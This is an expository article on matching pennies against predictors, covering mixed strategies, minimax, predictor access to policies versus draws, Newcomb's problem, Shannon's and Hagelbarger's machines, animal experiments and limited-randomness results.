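# Matching Pennies Against a Predictor: When Randomising Protects an Agent and When It Fails

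## The game, mixed strategies and what a predictor can know

In matching pennies, two players each put down a penny, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's. One player takes both coins if they match, and the other takes both if they differ. Game theorists treat it as the simplest case of pure conflict, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The player who wants the coins to match is the predictor, since matching an unseen coin means guessing it, and the other player is the evader.

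Textbooks advise the evader to toss the penny instead of choosing a side. Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, wrote that the point of randomising in such games is to deny the adversary any knowledge of how one makes up one's mind. The advice may fail when the opponent has watched the evader play for hours, owns a copy of the program that plays for the evader, or has read the evader's rule for choosing. Whether tossing the penny still protects the evader then depends largely on whether the opponent knows how it will land or only that the evader will toss it.

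### The payoffs, and why no fixed choice is stable

Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. In each cell below, the evader's payoff comes first.

| | Predictor shows heads | Predictor shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Evader shows heads | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Evader shows tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. If both players show heads, the evader would do better by switching to tails. The predictor would then want to switch to tails too, and the evader would want to go back to heads. In each of the four cells, one player would gain by switching. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player is doing as well as possible given what the other does. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium if the players can only use "pure" strategies, which means choosing heads or tails without randomising.

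Bellman (1957), in *The Theory of Games*, imagined how a player might arrive at the coin toss unaided. The player first sees no reason to expect heads rather than tails from the opponent, so every choice seems to win half the time and the player might as well always show heads. The player then worries that the opponent may have committed, for reasons unrelated to the game, to always showing the side that beats heads. Showing heads or tails at random with equal probability removes this worry, because the average gain is then zero against any opponent.

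A little algebra gives the same result without the guesswork. Let the evader show heads with probability p and the predictor with probability q, each independently of the other. A rule that picks each action with a stated probability is a mixed strategy. The coins differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The evader's expected payoff is the first quantity minus the second, which simplifies to

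−(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The predictor does best by always showing heads if p is above one half, and always showing tails if p is below it. The evader does best by always showing tails if q is above one half, and always showing heads if q is below it. So if either player favours one side, the other's best response is a fixed choice, and a fixed choice is never stable. Only p = q = 1/2 is stable, and the expected payoff there is zero. That zero is an average over many rounds, or over the possible outcomes of a single round, since one player loses a penny in every round.

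### The minimax theorem and the indifferent player

Suppose the evader must choose a strategy first, and the predictor replies knowing that strategy. If both are limited to pure strategies, the evader gets −1. If the predictor must go first instead, the evader gets 1. With mixed strategies, an evader who goes first can play each side with probability one half and guarantee an expected payoff of 0. A predictor who goes first can do the same and hold the evader to 0, so the order of play no longer matters.

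In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that the gap closes in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. Each such game has a single value. One player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a mixed strategy that concedes no more than that on average. The result was not obvious even to Émile Borel, who had begun a theory of games before von Neumann and, as Bellman recounts, at first believed that the general claim was false. Exploiting a player means holding their average payoff below the value they could have guaranteed, which in matching pennies is zero.

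At equilibrium, however, the predictor tosses a fair coin, and against that, oddly, always showing heads is exactly as good for the evader as tossing a coin. When q = 1/2, the second factor in the formula is zero, so the evader's expected payoff is zero whatever p is. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, connected this with a general feature of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A chooser may therefore toss a coin only when indifferent between the options, and even then is not obliged to.

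Each player in equilibrium must mix because the other would otherwise gain by changing strategy. The evader is indifferent between heads and tails only while q stays at one half, and q can stay there only while the predictor has nothing to gain by moving. If the evader drifts to heads three times in four, and the predictor notices and switches to heads for good, the evader loses half a penny a round on average. Zollman concluded that mixed strategies in games are about making somebody else uncertain, and rarely about being uncertain of one's own action.

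That explanation assumes that the predictor would notice any lean towards heads or tails. An evader who feels sure that this particular predictor favours tails should show heads to win, and expected utility theory has no rule that prefers a safe strategy as such. One can defend tossing a fair coin by arguing that the opponent will probably find out about any lean, or by adding a principle of caution to the theory. The first defence depends on the facts about the opponent.

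Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Game Theory*, a chapter drafted for a book on military planning, pointed out that the even mix is cautious but gains nothing from an opponent's poor play. If the predictor shows heads every time, an evader who tosses a fair coin averages zero, while one who always shows tails wins every round.

### Access to the policy and access to the draw

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing, including its probabilities and how they depend on what has happened so far. A draw is the outcome of randomising once, such as how a particular penny landed. A predictor can know the policy without knowing the draw.

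*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers AI agents, whose behaviour others may be able to predict by reading their source code or running a copy. In one example, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it first. The robot uses an internal random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. Learning this mixed strategy doesn't help Alice, but if her analysis also predicts the generator's output, she knows the robot's next move and wins every time.

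In matching pennies the levels of access come out as follows.

With no access, the predictor has to choose q without knowing p or the result of the coin flip. The evader can guarantee an expected payoff of 0, and the predictor can prevent the evader from doing better, so the value of the game is 0.

A predictor with access to the policy knows p and picks whichever side the evader favours, so the evader's expected payoff becomes −|2p − 1|. An evader who shows heads six times in ten loses a fifth of a penny a round on average, and one who always shows heads loses a penny a round. At p = 1/2 the expected payoff is still 0, because the evader favours neither side.

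A predictor with access to the draw sees how the coin landed and matches it, so the evader gets −1 for every value of p, even with a fair coin.

So the evader can announce that it is playing heads and tails with equal probability, and the predictor cannot use the information to improve its average return. Both of the predictor's replies have the same expected payoff against an even mix, whereas an announcement of "heads" would leave it one reply that is sure to win. Bellman considered the evader's freedom to declare its probabilities the fascinating thing about the game. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, counted it among the reasons the theory had once appealed to military analysts, who could in principle publish their strategy without lowering their expected gains.

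The same holds in every zero-sum game because of how one finds the safe strategy. One works out the worst the opponent could do to each possible mix, then chooses the mix whose worst case is least bad. An opponent who has read the policy can inflict that worst case but nothing worse. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used commitments of this kind to motivate the two guarantees, according to Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*.

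Outside zero-sum games, announcing a mixed strategy can be an advantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied games in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower then gives the best reply. They found that the leader's payoffs are at least as good as in the equilibria of the game where both move at once. In a zero-sum game they are equal, but the leader can gain when the players have some common interest, as in a trust game from Kovařík and colleagues. Alice may lend Bob $100,000. Bob's robot then either shares the profit, which gives each of them $20,000, or steals the loan. If nobody can see the robot's strategy, stealing is always better for Bob, so Alice refuses to lend and both get nothing. If Alice could read the robot's probabilities for free, she would lend whenever it shared at least five times in six, and a robot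 set at exactly that rate would earn Bob about $33,000 on average. But if reading costs her something, a robot at that rate leaves her no profit to cover it, so she again refuses to lend. None of this arises in matching pennies, where the players have no common interest.

### Where the access comes from, and what counts as a draw

A predictor can gain access to an agent's policy by ordinary means. A player who keeps to one strategy for years gives others time to learn it, and people who try to randomise in their heads leave patterns. Zollman reports that Annie Duke, a professional poker player, found that whenever she changed her play, her opponent Erik Seidel, who knew her well, adapted faster. She stopped trying to out-think him, adopted a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him. One match is weak evidence for the method, but it is a believable example of how an opponent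 can always seem one step ahead.

A "tell", the small mannerism that gives away a bluff, is more dangerous, because it reveals the draw. Zollman notes that randomising does no good once the opponent can see in a player's face how the coin landed. A predictor may also have only partial access to the draw. Suppose it reads the evader's fair coin correctly with probability r, where r is at least one half, and shows the side it reads. The evader's expected payoff is then 1 − 2r. If the reading is right six times in ten, the evader loses a fifth of a penny a round on average, the same as if the predictor knew that the evader favoured one side six to four.

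The timing of the randomising also matters. In the rock-paper-scissors example, Bob might use three robots, each able to make only one move, and pick one at random before Alice does her analysis. His overall probabilities are the same as before. But Kovařík and colleagues observe that even an analysis that could never predict a random number generator now reveals his exact move, because the chosen robot's design already fixes it. An evader who tosses the penny tonight and plays the result tomorrow is in the same position if the predictor can look at it in between.

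Conversely, a player with private information can do without a randomising device. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed this for poker in 1949, and Zollman gives a simplified version of their game. A bettor holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and a responder holds a visible one. Each puts in a dollar. The bettor may then bet two dollars more or check, and the responder may call a bet or fold. A bettor with the lower number can only win by bluffing. If the responder's number is one half, the bettor should bluff with half of the losing hands. The bettor can do this by flipping a coin on each losing hand, or by following a fixed rule of bluffing with any number below a quarter and checking with any number between a quarter and a half. Even a responder who knows this rule can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff, because that depends on the hidden number.

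John Harsanyi later generalised the idea by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly, in ways only that player knows. Each player then has a definite best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to the opponent. As the variations shrink towards zero, the apparent frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium, which are one half in matching pennies. On this account, the evader is protected because the predictor cannot see what determines the choice. A coin is one way to arrange this, but a passing mood would also work if it were equally hidden and equally balanced.

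### When the two escapes pay differently

The fair coin is the right mix for matching pennies only because heads and tails have the same payoffs. In a modified game, the evader gets 2 for escaping with heads, 1 for escaping with tails, and −1 when matched, and the predictor's payoff is always the negative of the evader's.

Suppose the evader shows heads with probability p. Its expected payoff is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if the predictor shows heads, and 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if the predictor shows tails. A predictor with access to the policy will choose the side that gives the evader the smaller payoff. As p rises from zero, the first payoff falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/5. The evader should therefore show heads with probability 2/5, which guarantees it 1/5 of a penny per round on average. A fair coin guarantees only 0, since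 the predictor can always show heads.

In equilibrium, the evader plays heads less often than tails, even though heads has the higher payoff. The predictor loses more by missing heads than by missing tails, so it has more reason to show heads, and does so three times in five. The evader's mix must make showing heads and showing tails equally worthwhile to the predictor, which requires playing heads less often to offset the larger loss from missing it.

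| What the predictor knows | Matching pennies, fair coin | Unequal escapes, heads 2/5 | Unequal escapes, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor draw | 0 | 1/5 | between 0 and 1/2 |
| The policy | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| The draw | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The top right entry is a range because the result depends on what the predictor does. An evader who tosses a fair coin may do better against a predictor who leans towards tails. An evader who plays the mix of two fifths gives up that chance, but gets a payoff that no predictor can lower without seeing the draw.

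### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The formula −|2p − 1| depends on the predictor's reply changing whenever p changes. Zollman asks why a player should assume this. When she considers raising p from one half to three quarters, she has to imagine her opponent's belief changing too, although her choice has no direct effect on that belief. Over many rounds, learning connects the two. For a single choice made after the prediction, it is not clear what the player should assume, and philosophers have argued about this for half a century using a different example.

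The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which it will be, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw the chooser taking that box alone, and nothing if it foresaw the chooser taking both. The predictor has since left, and the contents can no longer change. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet nearly everybody who takes one box walks away with a million, and nearly everybody who takes both walks away with a thousand. (Some versions add a penalty for choosers who let a coin decide.)

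Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser should pick the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect, including a past prediction. The chooser therefore assigns a single probability to the money being in the box and uses it to evaluate both acts.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the chooser should pick the act with the best expected outcome, given that they perform it. The act is evidence about the prediction, so the probability that the money is there, given the act, differs between the two acts. A follower of EDT can accept that nothing done now changes what the predictor did earlier.

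Functional decision theory (FDT) focuses on the procedure that produces an act, not on the act itself. If the predictor reached its guess by running the chooser's own decision procedure, or a faithful model of it, that procedure's output appears in both the prediction and the act. The chooser therefore asks which output would do best, given that the prediction and the act will agree. Unlike EDT, FDT ignores merely statistical correlations between act and prediction and considers only those that come from a shared procedure.

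Ratifiability, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is a test for choices. A choice is ratifiable if CDT still judges it best once the agent is sure of making it. When an evader plays a single round against a predictor who is nearly always right, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable. Once sure of showing heads, the evader expects the predictor to have foreseen heads, so tails looks better. Once sure of tails, the evader has the same reason to prefer heads. The evader's deliberation therefore circles between the two sides, as the two players did in the payoff table.

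## Machines that learn the habits of people, monkeys and rats

A predictor can learn an evader's policy by looking for habits, which are tendencies to favour one side in a particular circumstance. In the 1950s two researchers at Bell Laboratories built machines that detected such habits and used them to win at matching pennies. Later researchers tested better programs against people, and others tested programs against monkeys, mice and rats. The animal experiments bear on whether a player who keeps losing to a predictor can learn to stop being predictable.

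### How people choose when they try to be random

In 1937 the radio manufacturer Zenith sponsored a programme that tested its audience for telepathy. A roulette wheel picked a series of colours or symbols, panellists in a Chicago studio concentrated on each one, and listeners wrote down what they believed they had received. According to Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, the majority of listeners guessed right far more often than expected by chance. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who worked on the programme, found that this was because the audience's guesses followed much the same patterns in every broadcast, and ten of the wheel's fifteen random sequences happened to be ones that people like to guess.

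Goodfellow also asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to invent a sequence of five heads or tails, and 78% of them began with heads. A predictor who knew only this could show heads in the first round and win 78% of the time, and the evader would lose 0.56 of a penny on average. The radio audience tended to keep heads and tails nearly even and to avoid long runs, so it guessed HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, although a fair coin produces the two equally often. It also avoided HTHTH, presumably because perfect alternation looks too orderly.

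Psychologists' and economists' theories about such preferences leave out a lot. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete* compared the leading theories with the best possible prediction from the same data on how people perceive and generate randomness. These theories accounted for roughly 13 to 15% of the explainable variation. A machine that records what a player does, with no theory of why, may therefore pick up patterns that the theories miss.

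### The machines at Bell Laboratories

David Hagelbarger built the first of the two machines. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he suggested that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment might be useful to the telephone industry, which had many customers with changing needs. Matching pennies was a small test of the idea. The player called out "left" or "right" and pressed a button, and one of two lights came on. The machine won if the light matched the call.

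In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe the rules of both machines and report rebuilding them in software. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, classified the state of play by whether SEER had won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won or lost the last play. These combinations give eight states, and the machine kept two records for each.

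One record was a counter that went up by one whenever repeating the last choice would have won in that state, and down by one whenever changing would have won. It stopped at plus three and minus three, so old evidence soon lost its influence. The other record showed whether the machine had won its last two plays in that state. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. A player who dropped a habit could therefore exploit the machine only briefly before it went back to random choices.

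Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations but described them from the player's point of view. For each situation, it stored whether the player had repeated or switched sides the last two times it came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again and showed the matching side. Otherwise it chose at random. Both machines used rapidly rotating mechanical parts to make their random choices, according to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*.

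Shannon described the machine in a 1953 memo, and LiteratePrograms quotes his remark that it was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a player wins at this kind of game by reading his opponents. A player using von Neumann's minimax strategy needs no information about the opponent.

### A short run against Shannon's machine

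Suppose a player always repeats the same side after a win and switches after a loss. The table follows this player through twelve rounds against Shannon's machine. The first two rounds only supply the history that the machine needs. The machine's random choices are made up for the example, and the machine wins exactly half of the rounds in which it uses them.

| Round | Situation before the round | Player's last two responses to it | Machine shows | Player shows | Winner |
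|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none | tails (random) | heads | player |
| 2 | none yet | none | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 3 | won, same, lost | none | heads (random) | tails | player |
| 4 | lost, changed, won | none | tails (random) | tails | machine |
| 5 | won, same, lost | changed | tails (random) | heads | player |
| 6 | lost, changed, won | same | heads (random) | heads | machine |
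| 7 | won, same, lost | changed, changed | tails (predicted) | tails | machine |
| 8 | lost, changed, lost | none | tails (random) | heads | player |
| 9 | lost, changed, won | same, same | heads (predicted) | heads | machine |
| 10 | won, same, lost | changed, changed | tails (predicted) | tails | machine |
| 11 | lost, changed, lost | changed | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 12 | lost, changed, lost | changed, changed | tails (predicted) | tails | machine |

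After six rounds the score is three all. In round 7 the situation "won, same, lost" comes up for the third time. The player changed sides both times before, so the machine predicts another change and wins. By round 12 the player is changing sides after every loss. The machine predicts each change, so the situation stays at "lost, changed, lost", and the player will lose every round until they stop changing sides.

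Someone who follows a fixed rule can lose this badly even to an exploiter who doesn't know the rules of the game. Blum and Dutz (2024) proved this in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* for a family of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. The exploiter sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won. One opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the exploiter's last move. The exploiter tries each of the three moves in turn and notes the replies. Each reply shows what beats the exploiter's previous move, so after four rounds the exploiter can predict the next reply and beat it, and wins every round from the fifth onwards. Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy by preparing for whichever move the exploiter has played least, believing it is overdue. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter wins every round against this opponent from the ninth onwards.

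Real people stick to their habits only loosely, so the machines' advantage over them was much smaller. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. That is about 320 more wins than an even split. If the players had tossed fair coins, the machine's wins would have differed from an even split by 100 or more in only about one in twenty such contests. The players lost about a fifteenth of a penny a round on average, as much as if they had all played heads 53.3% of the time and the predictor had known it.

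### Beating the machines

A machine that bases its choices on a record of past play also follows patterns, which a player who knows its rules can exploit. According to Stanford University's *Shannon's work on AI*, a player can do this against Shannon's machine by tracking the contents of all its memory cells, repeating a pattern twice, and then breaking it.

This could win a player three rounds in four on average, compared with half for a fair coin. Suppose the machine has recorded "changed, changed" for the current situation. It will predict another change, so the player repeats their last choice and wins for certain. The record for that situation now holds two different responses, so the machine plays at random the next time the situation comes up. The player has an even chance of winning that round whatever they do, so they repeat their last choice again. The record then holds two matching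 responses, which sets up another certain win. The player therefore alternates between a certain win and an even chance each time the situation comes up.

Doing this in one's head for all eight situations is hard. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), citing Poundstone, reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine.

Hagelbarger and Shannon disagreed about whose machine was better, so they connected the two through a third machine that acted as umpire. Over several thousand plays, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result with software versions of the two machines. Hagelbarger's SEER led three of their ten games after 50 plays, but Shannon's machine led all ten after 100, with an average score of 55.8 to 44.2. They suggest that the early results were close to random because neither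 machine had collected enough data to predict well.

They then wrote a third predictor, which searches the opponent's whole history for the longest recent pattern that has occurred before and predicts that the opponent will follow it with the same move as before. On average over 100 plays, it beat SEER by 54.6 to 45.4 and Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7. Shannon's machine could find SEER's patterns, but its own play still had patterns that a predictor with a longer memory could find.

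### A program that models how the player reasons

Tian and colleagues started instead from a theory of how people think about an opponent. In their version of the game, a program hides treasure on the left or the right, and a human chooses where to dig and wins a coin if the two sides match. The program tries to predict where the human will dig and hide the treasure on the other side, so the human still has to avoid being predicted, even though winning now requires matching the program's choice.

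Cognitive hierarchy theory sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat its last choice. A player at any higher level assumes the opponent is one level below and chooses the best response.

- Level 0 digs where the treasure was last time.
- Level 1 expects the program to hide the treasure away from the last place the player dug, so digs on the side they did not choose last time.
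- Level 2 digs where the treasure was not last time.
- Level 3 digs in the same place as last time.

Level 4 makes the same choices as level 0, and the cycle starts again. Because there are only two sides, some levels also lead to the same choice. After a win, levels 0 and 3 dig on the same side again, while levels 1 and 2 change sides. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 change sides, while levels 2 and 3 stay. The program doesn't need to tell apart levels that lead to the same choice.

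The program must estimate how the player moves between levels. The model describes this movement with four unknown probabilities, two that apply after wins and two after losses. Each is the chance that a player whose level is in one of the overlapping pairs will stay in that pair. The program considers five possible values for each probability, which makes 625 combinations. It assumes that players follow their current level about 95% of the time and do the opposite otherwise.

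After every round it applies Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the combinations that made the player's actual choice more likely. It then hides the treasure on the side where it predicts the player will not dig. Occasionally it does the reverse to make its method harder for the player to work out.

Thirty volunteers each played two games of 150 rounds, one against this program and one against a program that chose left or right at random with equal probability. The order was random, and the volunteers didn't know they had two different opponents. The random program's total stayed close to zero. The predicting program's total kept rising through the game, and it finished ahead of 27 of the 30 volunteers. A random program would have finished ahead of about 14, since some games would have ended level.

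A small advantage in each round makes a program likely to win a long match, so it can beat 90% of people without predicting 90% of their choices. If all the volunteers had been equally predictable, a program that won between 55% and 56% of rounds would have beaten 90% of them over 150 rounds. Under the same assumption, Hagelbarger's 53.3% would have been enough to beat about three players in four.

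Tian and colleagues also ran their program against simulated players who followed the model exactly. Its winnings grew only slightly faster against them than against the volunteers, which they took as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about human play. But the program responds only to the pattern of staying and changing that the levels produce. It could not distinguish a player who reasoned in levels from one who produced the same pattern without thinking about the opponent, so the result is better evidence that people are predictable than that they reason in levels.

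### Monkeys against three kinds of computer

In 2004 Daeyeol Lee and colleagues published experiments in which rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against a computer. As *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* explains, the monkeys chose left or right by moving their eyes. They were rewarded if the computer had picked the same target, so the computer again had to predict the animal's choice and pick the other one. The researchers varied how much of the animal's history the computer used.

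The simplest opponent ignored the history and picked each target with probability one half. Against it, the monkeys tended to favour one of the two targets, according to the review *Neural correlates of economic game playing*. This bias did not lower their expected reward, since every strategy does equally well against such an opponent.

The next opponent, algorithm 1, used the monkey's past choices. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, a later analysis of data from three of the monkeys, describes the algorithm as testing hypotheses about biases in the monkey's play. It checked, for example, whether the monkey favoured one target overall or after a particular sequence of its own recent choices. If it found a reliable bias, it more often chose the target the monkey was less likely to pick, and if it found none, it picked at random. A monkey that kept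 favouring one target now lost rewards, and the monkeys shifted to choosing each target about half the time.

Their choices were still far from random. They tended to stay with a target that had just brought a reward and to leave one that had not. Algorithm 1 could not detect this habit. A monkey is rewarded for matching the computer, so staying after a win and switching after a loss both mean picking the target the computer has just picked. A monkey that follows the habit strictly therefore copies the computer's previous choice every time, and when the computer picks at random, the monkey's choices look random too. A program that examines only those choices will find no pattern in them, even though anyone who also knows which ones brought rewards could predict the monkey's next move with certainty.

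Algorithm 2 used both past choices and past rewards, and the monkeys began to lose rewards because of the habit. They relied on it less, and their choices became harder to predict. Lee and colleagues found that the bias shrank considerably but did not disappear. Lack of practice does not explain the remaining bias, since the three monkeys in the later analysis each played 35,504 to 70,111 rounds against algorithm 1 and then 28,344 to 45,770 against algorithm 2.

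The monkeys stopped favouring one target when doing so began to lose them rewards, and weakened their habit of following rewards only when that habit began to lose them rewards too. A monkey need not understand mixed strategies to behave this way. An animal that simply does more of what has recently been rewarded would stop favouring a target once the computer made that target less rewarding.

It also makes sense that a small bias should survive. If a monkey chooses one target 52% of the time and the computer takes full advantage, the monkey gets 48 rewards in a hundred rounds instead of 50, which gives it little to learn from. Small biases are also hard for the computer to detect. Distinguishing a 60% bias from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 100 rounds, but a 52% bias takes about 2,500. If the 52% bias appears in only one of eight equally common situations, the number rises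 to about 20,000. The computer in these experiments used only data from the current session, so it could easily have missed a slight bias.

### Rats that stop using their history

Researchers have since used much the same opponent with rodents. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* describes mice that licked a left or right spout and received water if their choice matched the computer's. The computer had the full record of choices and rewards from the session, as in algorithm 2. The mice needed about four weeks of daily training to learn the timing of the trials.

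*Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo and colleagues, 2014) tested rats against computer opponents of different strengths. Against opponents similar to those the monkeys had faced, the rats used the history of the game to try to outguess the computer. Against a stronger predictor that they could not outguess, their choices stopped depending on what had earned a reward before, and the computer could no longer predict them well enough to gain much.

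Tervo and colleagues traced the switch to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps animals use past outcomes to guide their choices. This region was less engaged than usual while the rats chose at random. It receives noradrenaline, a chemical that alters how brain cells respond, from a small cluster of brainstem cells called the locus coeruleus. In rats genetically modified to let the researchers control this input, increasing it made choices more random, and reducing it brought back choices based on the history of the game.

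The researchers could push the animals in either direction through one pathway. This suggests that the rat's brain has a way of setting aside what it has learned, and that a rat that can't find a winning pattern isn't just confused or uninterested. The rats' choices were unpredictable to the program they faced, but they may not have been strictly random. A program with a longer memory might have done better, just as the third predictor of Breazu and colleagues found patterns in Shannon's machine.

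People seem to make a similar switch from one round to the next. eLife's *Expect the unexpected* reports an experiment by Kikumoto and Mayr in which volunteers played a version of matching pennies against real or computer opponents, some easier to work out than others. After a win, the volunteers' next choice reflected what they believed about the opponent's strategy, but after a loss it depended less on earlier rounds and was closer to random. This difference also appeared in their brainwaves. A predictor should therefore have its best chance against such a player just after the player has won.

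## A player with too few random bits

A rat that stops using its history only has to be unpredictable to the program it faces. An evader who tosses a fair coin every round is safe from any predictor that cannot see the coin, but needs one toss per round. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) studied players with fewer random bits, where one bit is the result of one fair toss. If the evader lacks some fraction of the bits needed, a predictor with unlimited computing time can win that fraction of a penny per round. If the predictor's computing time is limited, the evader may need very few bits, but only if a conjecture that also underlies much of cryptography is true.

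### The majority method

Suppose the evader has (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, where γ is the share missing from a full supply of one bit per round. With 70 bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.3. The evader's program may turn these bits into moves in any way, including ways that depend on earlier rounds. The predictor knows the program but not the bits.

1. List every possible setting of the evader's bits, with the sequence of moves that the program would make from each.
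2. Count how many sequences on the list have heads in the coming round and how many have tails, and show the more common side. If they tie, show either.
3. When the evader's move appears, strike out every sequence that had the other side in that round.
4. Go back to step 2 with the sequences that remain.

All settings of the bits are equally likely, so the probability of heads is the share of sequences on the list that have heads. When two settings give the same sequence, the predictor keeps it on the list twice.

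Knowing the policy did not help the predictor against an evader who tossed a new coin each round, because past tosses carried no information about later ones. An evader with fewer than n random bits must base some later moves on bits it has already used, and the predictor can work out those bits from the record of play.

### Why the evader must lose

The proof adds up the money and information that the predictor gains in each round. Let p be the share of the remaining list that agrees with the majority, so p is between one half and one. The predictor wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is 2p − 1 pennies.

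For the information, take the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list, which is the number of bits the predictor still has to learn. If the majority was right, the list shrinks to a fraction p of its length, and the logarithm falls by log(1/p). If the majority was wrong, the list shrinks to a fraction 1 − p, and the logarithm falls by log(1/(1 − p)). The expected fall is therefore

H(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)),

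which is the binary entropy of p.

The two gains always add up to at least 1. When p is one half, the predictor's expected winnings are zero, but it learns one bit. When p is one, it wins a penny for certain and learns nothing. Between these points, the graph of H(p) curves above the straight line 2 − 2p that joins its ends. Adding 2p − 1 to 2 − 2p gives 1, so adding it to H(p) gives at least 1. At p = 3/4, for example, the expected gains are half a penny and 0.81 of a bit, which add up to 1.31.

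Over n rounds, then, the predictor's expected winnings in pennies plus the expected information it gains in bits total at least n. The evader started with only (1 − γ)n random bits, so the predictor can learn at most that many. Its expected winnings are therefore at least γn pennies, which means the evader loses at least γ of a penny per round on average.

No program for the evader can avoid this loss, but a simple one limits it to an average of γ pennies per round. The evader tosses a coin for each of the first (1 − γ)n rounds and plays fixed moves in the rest. It breaks even on average while the random bits last and can lose at most a penny in each of the remaining γn rounds.

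### Four rounds with two bits

For example, in a four-round game, γ is one half for an evader with two random bits. The evader tosses a coin in each of the first two rounds, then shows heads in the third and tails in the fourth. The predictor's list is HHHT, HTHT, THHT and TTHT.

| Round | Sequences left on the list | Majority share | Predictor's expected gain | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
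| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor wins two pennies in four rounds, or half a penny a round.

Leaving no round fixed in advance does not always help the evader. Suppose it shows tails only once and uses its two bits to choose the round, giving the sequences THHH, HTHH, HHTH and HHHT. Three of the four begin with heads, so the predictor shows heads. It keeps showing heads until the tails has appeared or only the last round is left, and from then on it knows the evader's moves. It finishes two pennies ahead against each of the first three sequences and four ahead against the last. The predictor gains two and a half pennies on average, or 0.625 a round, because uncertainty about where the tails will fall does not make up for the evader's lean towards heads.

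The majority method is a fixed rule tailored to one program. An evader who knew which list the predictor was using could write a new program that worked out the majority each time and showed the other side. It would win every round without any random bits. If either player has fewer than n bits, no Nash equilibrium exists. Suppose the evader is short by a share γ. In equilibrium, the predictor would have to earn at least γ a round, since the majority method would earn that much. But this contradicts the fact that the evader could at least break even by applying the same method to the predictor's program and showing the opposite side.

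Matching pennies over n rounds can still have an approximate equilibrium when both players have fewer than n random bits. In a γ-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ a round on average by switching strategy. Budinich and Fortnow proved that one exists if both players have (1 − γ)n bits, and that none exists if both have fewer. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extended the negative result to players with unlimited computing power in any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness. The number of bits they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

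### A predictor with limited time

The majority method soon becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. With 50 bits the list has about 10<sup>15</sup> entries, and a computer that handled a billion a second would need 13 days to go through it. With 100 bits it would need about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for some programs, but probably not for all. For example, an evader could show heads exactly when its bits satisfy a complicated logical formula. Finding the exact majority share would then mean counting all the formula's solutions, which computer scientists regard as at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

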